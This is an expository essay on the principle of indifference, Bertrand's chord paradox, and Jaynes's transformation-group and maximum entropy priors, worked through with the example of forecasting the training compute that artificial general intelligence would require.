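# Jaynes's invariance and maximum entropy priors as repairs to the principle of indifference

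## Why the principle of indifference gives conflicting answers

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing known favours one over another. Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the early mathematics of chance, and John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave it its present name in *A Treatise on Probability*. Its well-known defect is that its answer changes with how someone describes the possibilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that symmetry arguments and a rule called maximum entropy remove this defect, and the statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had earlier proposed related rules. Whether such methods give a single answer or leave a choice to be made on other grounds matters most when data are scarce.

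Under Keynes's version of the rule, alternatives are equally probable relative to what a person knows if that knowledge contains no reason to expect one rather than another. In the standard example, exactly one of a die's six faces can land on top, and someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the faces gives each a probability of 1/6. Jaynes (1973) pointed out in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the usual odds for poker hands likewise assume that all arrangements of the cards are equally likely, and that people trust those odds enough to bet on them.

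When a problem comes with a fixed list of n alternatives, the principle gives each one probability 1/n whatever they are called, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Regrouping the alternatives, however, can change their probabilities. Keynes imagined someone who has no evidence about the colour of a book. The book is either red or not red, so "red" gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 1/2 each, so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours add up to more than 1. This is an example of partition dependence, in which the principle's answer varies with how one divides up or measures the possibilities.

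The conflict also affects what people learn from evidence. A *prior* is the probability distribution someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the one they hold afterwards. Under Bayes's theorem, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence.

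Keynes borrowed an example from Johannes von Kries. Two cards from different packs lie face down, someone turns one over, and it is black. How probable is it that the other is black too? Applying the principle of indifference to the number of black cards (none, one or two) gives each number a prior probability of 1/3. The likelihoods of turning up black are then 0, 1/2 and 1, so the posterior probability that both cards are black is 2/3. Applying the principle to the four arrangements (black-black, black-red, red-black, red-red) gives each a prior probability of 1/4, and the posterior probability is 1/2.

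Keynes preferred to apply indifference to the arrangements, but this has drawbacks. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each black or white. Indifference over arrangements gives a probability of about 96% that between 40 and 60 balls are black, while indifference over the number of black balls gives about 21%. Worse, under the arrangements prior, the colors of the balls already drawn don't change the probabilities for the rest. After 99 black draws without replacement, the last ball still has a probability of 1/2 of being black. The principle alone does not determine which prior to use.

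### Continuous quantities

The possible values of a continuous quantity cannot be listed and counted, so its probability is described by a *density*, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the quantity lies in that range. The natural equivalent of "equal probability for each possibility" is a flat curve, called a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to ranges of equal length.

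Suppose a forecaster knows only that training the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do) will take between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in which people measure the computation that goes into training. A uniform prior on FLOP gives a requirement below 10^28 a probability of

(10^28 − 10^26) / (10^30 − 10^26) ≈ 0.0099,

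or about 1%. But a forecaster might just as well think in orders of magnitude. The exponent lies between 26 and 30, a uniform prior on the exponent puts half of the probability below 28, and the answer is 50%. A third forecaster could ask how many such training runs a stock of 10^30 FLOP would pay for. That number lies between 1 and 10,000, a requirement below 10^28 means more than 100 runs, and a uniform prior on the number of runs makes this 99% probable. All of them have the same information, and each has applied the principle without an arithmetical slip.

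The formula for a change of variable shows what has happened. Let x be the requirement in FLOP, with density p(x), and let y be its logarithm to base 10, with density q(y). A small stretch of the x scale and the matching stretch of the y scale describe the same event and must carry the same probability, so

q(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|.

The last factor measures how many FLOP a small step in the exponent covers. For a base-10 logarithm it equals x ln 10, so it grows tenfold with each unit of y. If p is flat, q grows at the same rate, and the four tenfold ranges from 10^26 to 10^30 receive about 0.09%, 0.9%, 9% and 90%. If q is flat instead, p is proportional to 1/x. This is the *log-uniform* prior, which gives each of those ranges 25%. A flat density stays flat only if the new scale is the old one multiplied by a constant, with perhaps another constant added. It therefore stays flat when we switch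 from FLOP to trillions of FLOP, but not when we take logarithms or reciprocals.

The change-of-variables formula converts any given prior consistently from one scale to another, but a conflict appears when someone applies indifference afresh on the new scale. Under what Rathmanner and Hutter call the reparametrization invariance principle, applying a rule for choosing priors directly to the new variable should give the same result as applying it to the old variable and then converting. Indifference fails this test for continuous quantities. A uniform prior on a number between 0 and 1 gives a value below 1/4 a probability of 1/4, while a uniform prior on the number's square root gives the same event a probability of 1/2. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) observes that someone with only vague knowledge of a parameter θ has equally vague knowledge of 1/θ and log θ. The conflict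 therefore can't be resolved by claiming ignorance of the quantity itself but not of its transforms.

Keynes considered a substance whose specific volume (volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. Indifference about the volume gives a probability of 1/2 that it is below 2. Indifference about physical density, the reciprocal of specific volume, gives the same event a probability of 3/4. He added that a suitable function of the volume could make the two parts of any division of the interval equally probable. He attributed the conflict to the scales, which he considered conventions. They put the states of a substance in the right order, but equal steps between the numbers need not match equal steps in the property itself. This explains the conflict for specific volume better than for training compute. Operations can be counted, and 2 × 10^28 of them is twice as many as 10^28, yet the answers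 still run from 1% to 99%. So even a natural scale for measuring a quantity may not be the one on which a uniform distribution represents ignorance.

Many problems lack the convenient end points of that example. If a quantity can take any positive value, no flat curve can be a probability density, because a constant height over an infinite range encloses an infinite area. A prior whose total is infinite is called *improper*. It is not a probability distribution, but combining it with data can still produce one. For example, a flat prior over all possible values of a length, combined with one measurement whose error follows a bell curve, gives a bell-shaped posterior centred on the measurement. Before the measurement, however, the prior does not assign a probability to the length being under a metre.

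### Random chords, and wine mixed with water

The best-known example of the conflict comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1889. Someone draws a chord of a circle at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? (Bertrand asked about a shorter chord; most later writers ask about a longer one.) Each of his three answers spreads probability evenly over something different:

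- **The distance from the centre of the circle to the chord.** A chord is longer than the triangle's side if it passes within half a radius of the centre. Half of the possible distances satisfy this, so the answer is 1/2.
- **The points where the chord meets the circumference.** Fix one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer if its other end falls on the arc between the two opposite corners, which is a third of the circumference, and the answer is 1/3.
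- **The position of the chord's midpoint within the circle.** The midpoint has to fall inside a concentric circle of half the radius. That smaller circle has a quarter of the area, which makes the answer 1/4.

The formula for changing variables applies here too. Let the circle have radius 1 and let d be the distance of the chord from the centre. If the distance is uniform, d has density 1 between 0 and 1. If the midpoint is uniform over the disc, d has density 2d, because a thin ring far from the centre has more area than one of the same width close in. If the end points are uniform on the circle, d has density 2/(π√(1 − d²)), which also favours chords near the edge. The areas under these curves from 0 to 1/2 give probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3.

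In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel explains that applying the principle to a continuum requires a collection of subsets that can have probabilities and a *measure*, a rule that gives each of these subsets a size. The principle can then assign equal probabilities to subsets of equal size. Length seems to be the natural measure for a line segment, but the set of all chords of a circle has no natural measure. It has to be given one through a function that matches chords with points on a line or in a plane. Infinitely many functions would do, so Shackel thinks a suitable choice could probably produce any answer between 0 and 1. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (2015), Gyenis and Rédei likewise read the paradox as a proof that relabelling the random events in a problem does not in general preserve their probabilities.

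Richard von Mises, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, gave a simpler example without geometry. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the fraction of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the probability is 1/2. But we can also describe the mixture by its ratio of water to wine, which lies between 0 (pure wine) and 1 (equal parts). A mixture that is at least three-quarters wine has a ratio of at most 1/3, so a uniform prior on the ratio gives a probability of 1/3. The ratio of wine to water runs from 1 to infinity, so a uniform prior on it is improper and gives no answer.

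### The two main responses

Jaynes thought we would lose too much by concluding from these conflicts that the principle is false, because it has produced correct predictions in physics as well as in card games. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell worked out the viscosity and other properties of gases by deciding which molecular states were equally possible. He had no frequency data on the molecules, but experiments confirmed his predictions.

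Robert (2010), in *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, writes that the dispute has little appeal today because statisticians now treat priors as reference tools for handling data, not as expressions of truth. This is reasonable when data are plentiful, because the likelihood then dominates and sensible priors lead to much the same posterior. It is less reasonable for a forecast of the first AGI, which has no earlier case to learn from.

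Defenders of the principle have mostly responded in one of two ways. The first builds on Bertrand's own view that the question is ill-posed. On this response, "at random" covers several different problems, and the conflict disappears once someone specifies how the chord is produced. Shackel calls this the Distinction strategy. The second, which he calls the Well-posing strategy, is to argue that the question as it stands has one right answer, which some further principle reveals. Jaynes, its best-known advocate, argued from symmetry that the answer is 1/2. In 2007 Shackel judged that neither strategy had succeeded. In his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he proposes instead to restrict the cases to which the principle applies, on the basis of a more general principle about knowledge.

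Keynes's repair shows how hard it is to draw such a boundary. He allowed the principle only for alternatives that nobody can split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails the test because it splits into black, blue and the rest. Every range of specific volumes fails too, so the principle doesn't apply there. For chords, he argued that the three answers treat the chord as the limit of thin areas of different shapes, and so belong to different problems. Training compute might pass, because operations come in whole numbers and "exactly n operations" looks indivisible. Indifference over every n then brings back the uniform prior on FLOP, which puts 1% of the probability below 10^28. Keynes could reject that prior, since he also required the relevant evidence to bear on all the alternatives in the same way. But he conceded that judgments of relevance are not easily reduced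 to rule, and a forecaster who thinks in orders of magnitude will judge differently from one who does not. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, objects to any general appeal to the finest division. With two tossed coins, it seems right to give 1/4 to each of the four outcomes because the problem already includes information about the coins.

A successful repair must meet three requirements. It must give "below 10^28 FLOP" the same probability whether the forecaster works in FLOP, exponents or numbers of runs. It must select a single prior, because a rule that permits a whole family of priors leaves the forecaster with no way to choose among them. It must also answer the original question; Shackel objects that Jaynes solves a narrower problem instead.

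Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that no probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 2 stays the same both when someone cuts the interval into equal pieces and shuffles them, and when someone stretches some pieces and squeezes others. A distribution that did would favour no part of the interval, in a very strong sense. Only a uniform distribution stays the same under every shuffle, and it puts half of the probability between 0 and 1. Squeezing that half of the interval into the space from 0 to 1/2, and expanding the rest to fill the gap, changes the distribution, because half of the probability now lies between 0 and 1/2, where a uniform distribution would put a quarter.

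The principle of indifference therefore does not determine how to measure the size of a set of possibilities. Sassoli de Bianchi, who defends a version of the Distinction strategy, takes the measure from the physical object. The symmetries of the plane fix one natural measure for a stick thrown onto it, and two pebbles tossed onto the circumference have another. An unknown such as the compute that AGI needs has no comparable physical setup, so a defender of the principle has to say what determines the measure instead.

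## Jaynes's answer to Bertrand's problem and the objections to it

Jaynes agreed with the critics that people go wrong when they apply the principle of indifference directly to events, because they rely on intuition to decide which events are equally possible. Different intuitions lead to Bertrand's answers of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes proposed applying the principle to whole problems instead. If two problems leave someone in the same state of knowledge, that person must assign the same probabilities in both.

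To get an answer from this rule, Jaynes also presumed that the question has a definite answer. Bertrand did not give the circle's size or position, so if his question has a single answer, that answer can't depend on either. Every circumstance that a problem leaves unstated therefore gives a symmetry that the solution must respect. Together the symmetries form a *transformation group*, a set of changes, such as shifts or rescalings, that turn a problem into an equivalent one. Many of these symmetries are useless, such as the one Jaynes noted from Bertrand's leaving out the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay. Others help solve the problem. For example, a question about poker hands leaves the order of the deck before the shuffle unstated, so the odds must stay the same under every rearrangement of the 52 cards. This leads to the usual calculation without a separate judgment that all deals are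 equally likely.

Henri Poincaré had already asked which distribution of random lines stays the same under rotations and shifts of the plane. Jaynes thought later writers ignored Poincaré's result because Bertrand never stated that the distribution has this property. Jaynes derived the property from what Bertrand left unspecified, together with the presumption that the question has a definite answer.

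### From symmetry to 1/2

In Jaynes's version, someone tosses a long straw onto a circle of radius R, and the straw crosses it. He described the chord by the polar coordinates (r, θ) of its midpoint, measured from the circle's centre, and looked for the density f(r, θ) of midpoints per unit area. Each step of the derivation combines two equations. One relates two observers' descriptions of the same straws, and holds whether or not the problem has symmetry. The other requires the observers' densities to have the same form, because they face equivalent problems.

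The first requirement is rotational invariance. Two observers who view the circle from directions that differ by an angle α describe the same straws, so their densities f and g satisfy f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α). They also have the same information, so f and g must be the same function. Both equations can hold for every α only if the density depends on r alone. All three of Bertrand's solutions meet this requirement.

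For scale invariance, draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre, and let h be the density of midpoints for the straws that cross it. A straw that crosses the small circle has the same midpoint in both circles, so h is f conditioned on the midpoint lying inside the small circle:

h(r) = f(r) / (2π ∫₀^(aR) f(u) u du).

Because the problem does not state the circle's size, the small circle poses a scaled-down copy of the original problem. This gives a² h(ar) = f(r), and the two equations together give

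a² f(ar) = 2π f(r) ∫₀^(aR) f(u) u du.

The solutions are

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q can be any positive number.

Scale invariance therefore does not settle Bertrand's question. Under this density the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, so a long chord has probability (1/2)^q, which can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. Bertrand's 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and his 1/4 to q = 2. Scale invariance does exclude his third solution, in which the end points are uniform on the circumference, because the same rain of straws would then produce different proportions of long chords on circles of different sizes. If the proportion were a third on one circle, it would be 48% on a concentric circle half the size.

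Shifting the circle fixes the exponent q. If the circle moves a distance b without changing size, a straw whose midpoint was at (r, θ) passes at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. Observers of the two circles must use the same density, with the same q, and must give any bundle of straws the same probability because the straws are the same. The probability of a narrow bundle is proportional to r^(q−1) for one observer and to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for the other. These agree for every bundle only if q = 1. With q = 2, a bundle that passes 0.2R from the old centre and 0.6R from the new one would be three times as probable for the second observer as for the first.

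The result is f(r) = 1/(2πRr), which makes the chord's distance from the centre uniform and gives a long chord a probability of 1/2. Jaynes noted that shifts alone determine this density, but he still had to check that it also satisfies the rescaling symmetry. If it had not, no distribution would have satisfied all the symmetries, and the problem would have had no solution.

### The straw experiment and the argument from skill

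So far the density only describes a state of knowledge. Jaynes acknowledged that having no reason to prefer one event over another does not make them equally frequent. Still, he and Charles Tyler tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses into ten groups. Jaynes reported an "embarrassingly low" value of chi-squared, meaning a very close fit to the predicted distribution, but did not give the counts. The sample was large enough to separate Bertrand's answers, because a probability of 1/2 implies about 64 long chords, give or take 6, while 1/3 implies about 43 and 1/4 implies 32.

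Jaynes explained the agreement by arguing that any other result would take improbable skill. His derivation implies that a rain of straws that does not follow the predicted distribution must produce different distributions on different circles. Someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle surely can't arrange for neighbouring circles to receive different patterns. Strictly, this holds only for a tosser with no skill, and Jaynes accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. He had no general proof that symmetry arguments predict frequencies, but he had found no counterexample in about a dozen problems.

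Jaynes's answer involves two ideas that, according to van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), people have tended to treat as one since Leibniz. The first is to treat missing information as a constraint on the answer. The second is to assume that physical processes, when nothing constrains them, produce each possibility equally often. Jaynes's derivation relies only on the first idea, but his prediction about frequencies also relies on the argument from skill, which depends on facts about how people toss straws.

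Buffon's needle is a famous earlier success of the same kind. Someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. Indifference about its position and angle gives a probability of 1/π that it crosses a line, and van Fraassen reports that repeated experiments have agreed very well. But Buffon's problem specifies the needle and the floor, while Bertrand's doesn't specify that the chord is produced by throwing straws.

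### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the choice of straws determined the answer. When Jaynes shifted the circle, he kept the straw where it was, so the chord had a new midpoint. Drory instead imagines a straw impaled on a dart. The dart lands inside the circle, and someone turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle had been slightly to one side, the same dart would have marked the midpoint of a different chord. Invariance under shifts now requires the density at the dart's position to be the same whether one measures its distance from the old centre (r) or the new one (r′). This means r^(q−2) = r′^(q−2) for all such pairs, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

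He gets a probability of 1/3 using a spinner. An experimenter spins a needle at the centre of the circle, walks in the direction it points until reaching the circumference, spins it again there and draws a line along it. Two angles describe the chord. Rescaling or moving the circle beforehand changes neither angle, so those symmetries do not restrict the angles' probability density. But the problem does not specify which way the experimenter faces at either spin. The density must therefore stay the same when the reference directions for the two angles are rotated independently, which means it must be constant.

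Someone defending Jaynes could call these procedures contrived, since a tossed straw lands without regard to the circle, whereas the spinner has to start at its centre and the impaled straw has to be adjusted by hand. Drory answered with a procedure that produces chords directly. He stood a thin pointed stick upright at a random point on the circumference and let it fall. The only shifts that make sense here keep the release point on the circumference, and they amount to rotations about that point. The angle of fall must therefore be uniformly distributed, and the answer is again 1/3. In 700 releases the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were long. The expected number is 121 if the probability is 1/3 and about 181 if it is 1/2, which is more than six standard deviations from the observed count.

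This leaves the prediction for tossed straws intact but removes most of the support the straw experiment gave to 1/2 as the answer to Bertrand's question. Each experiment confirms the symmetry argument for its own procedure, but neither shows which procedure "at random" refers to.

### What the question leaves open

Shackel accepts the mathematics as a solution for straws but objects to the step that fixed q. The argument about shifts relies on straight lines that cut both circles, so that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses the chord on the same line in the other. Bertrand asked about a chord of any circle, and his question doesn't link chords in different circles this way. Without the link, two observers could both use q = 2 and never disagree about a shared event.

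Drory points out that, even for straws, Jaynes's result holds exactly only if the straws are infinitely long. A finite straw can completely cover a short chord from more positions than it can a long chord. If straws twice as long as the circle's diameter land with uniformly distributed positions and directions, and only those that cross the whole circle count, the probability of a long chord is about 43%.

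Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, shows formally how little indifference requires without the link. In his system, the principle requires that any exchange of names that leaves the background assumptions unchanged also leave the probability of every statement unchanged. His assumptions describe a disc, an inscribed triangle, a chord, and regions of the disc located relative to a point on its edge. The only exchanges that leave these assumptions unchanged are rotations, so the distribution of midpoints must look the same in every direction. But for any number p from 0 to 1, some assignment satisfies the principle and gives a long chord probability p. One such assignment places probability p on midpoints within half a radius of the centre and the rest further out, with the direction chosen at random.

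Shifting or rescaling the disc has no effect in this system because the named regions move and scale with it. Swanson's theorem is consistent with Jaynes's derivation, which adds a second circle crossed by the same straws, and it supports Shackel's view that this addition is decisive.

Redescription is still a problem in Swanson's system. His principle does not constrain the distribution of a number c known only to lie between 0 and 1. If someone also introduces a number d, defined as 1 − c, the distribution of c has to be symmetric around 1/2. With another definition of d, c must be as likely to fall below 1/3 as above it. He explains that each definition changes the background information, because nothing then identifies which of the two numbers was the original. His position is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on which definitions someone has written down.

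Maximum entropy does not help either. This rule chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known constraints. Shackel and Rowbottom find in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that it solves the chord problem no better than indifference does and creates a further paradox.

### Specifying the procedure

The best reply uses the Distinction strategy and applies symmetry only once someone has specified a procedure, a use of symmetry that Drory himself recommends. A person who tosses a straw does not directly select the chord's midpoint, so we get the distribution of midpoints from the symmetries of straw-tossing, not from indifference. Those symmetries give a density with a sharp peak at the centre of the circle, which few people would have guessed.

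Sassoli de Bianchi has developed this reply furthest. He separates the "easy" problem of specifying what physical object someone tosses from the "hard" problem of specifying what "at random" means when we don't know how they toss it. For the hard problem, he averages over all possible ways of tossing. Shackel had considered and rejected this kind of averaging in 2007, under the name meta-indifference. An average requires weights, infinitely many sets of weights are possible, and choosing one by indifference recreates the original paradox at a higher level.

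Sassoli de Bianchi proves that, for a specified object, the choice of weights does not matter as long as they favour no part of the range. Suppose the range of positions is divided into n cells of equal length, and exchanging any two cells leaves the weights on the ways of tossing unchanged. Every cell must then have the same average probability, which is 1/n because the averages add up to 1. All such weightings therefore give the same uniform average. The resulting probability is 1/2 for a stick (in agreement with Jaynes), 1/3 for two pebbles tossed onto the circumference, and 1/4 for one pebble tossed into the disc to mark the midpoint.

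This answers the charge of regress, but as Sassoli de Bianchi concedes, the measure of length still has to come from the object and not from indifference. In *Are quantum measurements universal?*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) uses this average to derive the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of quantum measurements, and the sizes of the cells again come from the geometry of his model. He regards it as largely a matter of taste whether we say this solves Bertrand's paradox or shows the question to be incomplete. The difference matters for Jaynes, who claimed that the question was well posed as it stood.

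Van Fraassen, whom Shackel quotes with approval, complains that the principle of indifference was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, and that nobody needs it once they know which quantity is uniform. The complaint is fair where there is no procedure to describe, but it is too harsh on Jaynes's method in the case of straws, where the description of the procedure specifies no uniform quantity and Jaynes has to derive one from the symmetries.

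### Too many symmetries

Von Mises's mixture of wine and water is a case of that kind, and Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to it unambiguously. He suggested that the problem might be overdetermined, rather than underdetermined as most people say, because so much is unstated that no distribution can have all the resulting symmetries.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every smooth relabelling of the mixtures counts as a symmetry if it keeps them in order and leaves the end points (half wine and pure wine) in place. One such relabelling carries three-quarters wine to 51% wine, and another carries it to 99%. "Less than three-quarters wine" must then have the same probability as "less than 51% wine" and "less than 99% wine", which no density allows.

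Jaynes's solution requires deciding which relabellings leave the problem the same, and he had no general rule for that. He proposed presuming that a problem has a definite solution until an analysis of all its symmetries proves otherwise, and he considered the inability to tell whether a problem is well posed a major weakness of statistical practice. His 1968 priors for scale quantities avoid the difficulty by requiring invariance under changes of unit rather than every relabelling.

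## Log-uniform and maximum entropy priors, tested on training compute

Changing the unit of measurement adds no information about the quantity measured. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) derived a formula for a prior from this observation. He used the rule that equivalent problems must get the same probabilities, which he later applied to Bertrand's chord problem.

### From a change of unit to 1/x

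Suppose one forecaster measures an unknown positive quantity x in FLOP, and another uses a different unit, so that the second forecaster's number is ax. Let f be the first forecaster's density and g the second's. As with the straws, there are two equations. The forecasters describe the same quantity, so matching ranges must carry the same probability, which means f(x) = a g(ax). And if neither knows anything about the size of the quantity, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function. Together these give

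f(x) = a f(ax) for every positive a.

Setting x = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform prior.

Jeffreys had already recommended 1/x for positive quantities, because the rule gives the same result for x as for any power of x. This settles the conflict between the three forecasters who placed the AGI requirement between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. If x is that requirement, the number of runs that 10^30 FLOP would allow is proportional to x^−1, so a log-uniform prior on either quantity gives a 50% probability that the requirement is below 10^28 FLOP, the same as the flat prior on the exponent.

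Jaynes concluded that the rule applies only to a *scale parameter*, one that stretches or shrinks the distribution of the data without changing its shape. The typical size of a measurement error is an example. Other positive quantities can need a very different prior. Suppose θ can be any real number and the problem looks the same after any shift of θ. This invariance gives θ a flat prior. If θ = σ − 1/σ for a positive quantity σ, then σ has a density proportional to 1 + 1/σ², whereas the rule would give 1/σ.

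The prior is also improper, since it gives equal weight to infinitely many tenfold ranges. Jaynes accepted that real ignorance never extends this far, because no practical problem stays the same when its scale changes from an atom to a galaxy. He held that the 1/x form still applies within whatever range someone is ignorant about, but the symmetry does not determine where that range begins and ends.

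The derivation has another weak point. Multiplying an improper prior by a constant does not change the posterior, so one could require only that f and g agree up to a constant factor. Every power of x would satisfy this weaker condition, including a flat density. Jaynes's stricter equation requires "between 1 and 10 units" to have the same weight whatever the unit is. This is reasonable for someone who hears a number without its unit, but a forecaster knows that the unit is FLOP.

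Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects to the same step. If one observer counts minutes and the other seconds, both know the count in seconds will be 60 times the count in minutes, so their situations are not interchangeable. Jaynes presumed this difference is too small to matter. Norton finds the presumption plausible but weaker than the perfect symmetry that would compel both observers to use the same function.

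### Whether the AGI requirement qualifies

The compute that AGI needs is not a scale parameter in Jaynes's sense, because it does not determine the spread of any set of observations. It also has a natural unit, the single operation. The best argument for treating it as a scale parameter anyway is that the main uncertainties are multiplicative. For example, better algorithms can cut the requirement by an unknown factor.

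Experience with current models supports this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. If efficiency matters this much, it makes sense to think about the requirement in ratios, and so on a logarithmic scale. But the log-uniform prior also assumes that every tenfold range is equally probable, which does not follow from the fact that the uncertainties multiply.

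It also matters which compute is counted. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* uses "training compute" to mean the final training run alone. By that measure, GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, but it probably took more when experiments are included. A log-uniform prior on the final run's compute implies a log-uniform prior on the total if the total is a fixed multiple of the final run, but not if experiments add an amount that doesn't grow in proportion to it.

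### An illustrative range

A forecaster who accepts the 1/x form still needs two end points. The largest training run so far is a natural lower one, assuming it fell short of AGI. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, citing a New York Times graphic based on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. An undated overview by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Both figures are just below 10^27, so the range can start there.

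Even this end point depends on what counts as AGI. *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* (Martindale, 2026) reports OpenAI's description of the model but adds that benchmarks suggest it has many of the usual weaknesses. Someone who took that description to mean AGI would have to put the requirement below 10^27.

The upper end matters more. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates. If the requirement lies between 10^27 and 10^35 FLOP, the range contains eight tenfold steps, each with a probability of 12.5%. An upper end of 10^31 gives four steps at 25% each, and an upper end of 10^41 gives fourteen at about 7% each. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the probability of reaching the requirement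 in that time ranges from about 7% to 25%, depending on the upper end.

The prior's upper limit also determines how the forecast changes if AGI fails to arrive. Under a log-uniform prior from 10^27 to 10^35 FLOP, the first tenfold increase in training compute has a 1/8 chance of producing AGI. If runs reach 10^28 FLOP without producing it, the chance for the next tenfold increase rises to 1/7, then to 1/6 if that increase also fails. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 10^34 FLOP, the prior implies that the last increase is certain to produce it.

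### Power-law tails

A forecaster can avoid a sharp upper cutoff by letting the probability decline gradually. Let M be the compute used in the largest training run so far, and let S(a) be the probability that AGI needs more than a times M. Because a is a ratio, S does not depend on the unit of compute, whatever shape S has. So once there is a reference point such as M, requiring only that the prior not depend on the unit allows a very wide range of priors.

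One way to narrow the choice is to add another symmetry. Suppose that when runs have grown to aM without producing AGI, the forecaster faces the same problem as before, with a larger M. Then S(ab) = S(a) S(b), and the solutions that decline are

S(a) = a^(−k), with k greater than 0.

The probability that the requirement lies within a factor a of today's maximum is therefore 1 − a^(−k). For a = 10, this is 90% if k = 1 and 21% if k = 0.1. Symmetry does not fix k, just as scale invariance alone left an exponent free in Bertrand's problem. The probability that AGI needs more than 10^35 FLOP is 16% if k = 0.1 and one in a hundred million if k = 1.

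The power law's density is proportional to x^(−1−k), which approaches 1/x as k approaches zero. Unlike the log-uniform prior with an upper bound, it gives each new tenfold increase in compute the same chance of success however many have failed. How, if at all, past failures should change that chance is a substantive question about AI, and a change of unit has no bearing on it.

### Maximum entropy

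Maximum entropy starts from what someone does know. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy H is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable. The rule maximises H subject to the known constraints. Jaynes required these constraints to be testable, meaning that for any proposed distribution we can determine whether it agrees with them. "The average exponent is 30" is testable, but we have no way to check a distribution against "a respected engineer was pleased by the idea of a requirement above 10^30".

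If the eight tenfold steps between 10^27 and 10^35 are numbered 1 to 8, maximum entropy with no further constraint gives each step a probability of 12.5%, as the principle of indifference does. If the forecaster somehow knows that the average step is 3, instead of the 4.5 that equal probabilities give, maximum entropy makes each step about 73% as probable as the one below it. The probabilities then fall from 29% for the first step to 3% for the eighth. Many other distributions have the same average, but they are all less spread out, as measured by entropy.

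Jaynes defended this measure by counting. If an experiment with three possible outcomes is repeated 12 times, the results can divide evenly, four of each, in 34,650 different orders. Ten of the first outcome and one of each of the others can occur in only 132. As the repetitions increase, nearly all the sequences that satisfy the constraints have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution. If the observed frequencies persistently differ from it, some constraint is missing. In Jaynes's account, this happened in physics around 1900, when J. W. Gibbs's version of the method gave wrong heat capacities because it left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels.

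The argument is strong where an experiment can be repeated, but it treats every detailed sequence of outcomes as equally possible, which is itself a judgment of indifference. Jaynes held that maximum entropy remains the most honest description of what someone knows even when no experiment is possible. Applying it to AGI means doing without the feedback that helped the physicists, because the first system to cross the threshold will supply only one observation, too late for the forecast.

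Continuous quantities bring back the original difficulty. The obvious substitute for the sum, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, changes when someone switches from FLOP to exponents. Jaynes instead took a list of separate points, let them become ever more closely packed, and arrived at

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

Here m(x) is the *base measure*, which describes how densely the points are packed around each value. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. The result now depends on m rather than on the scale.

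If the forecaster knows only that x lies in a certain range, the maximum entropy prior is m*, the base measure m divided by its total over that range. This is because the entropy equals a constant minus ∫ p log(p/m*) dx. That integral is never negative, and it is zero only when p = m*. If the range is 10^27 to 10^35 FLOP, a constant m gives the top factor of ten a 90% probability, while m = 1/x gives it 12.5%. Jaynes said explicitly that, apart from a constant factor, m is the prior for complete ignorance. He derived m from transformation groups, so for continuous quantities maximum entropy needs the argument about units and can't replace it.

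Further knowledge adds exponential factors to m. With a uniform m over all positive values and a known mean μ, the result is the exponential distribution,

p(x) = (1/μ) e^(−x/μ).

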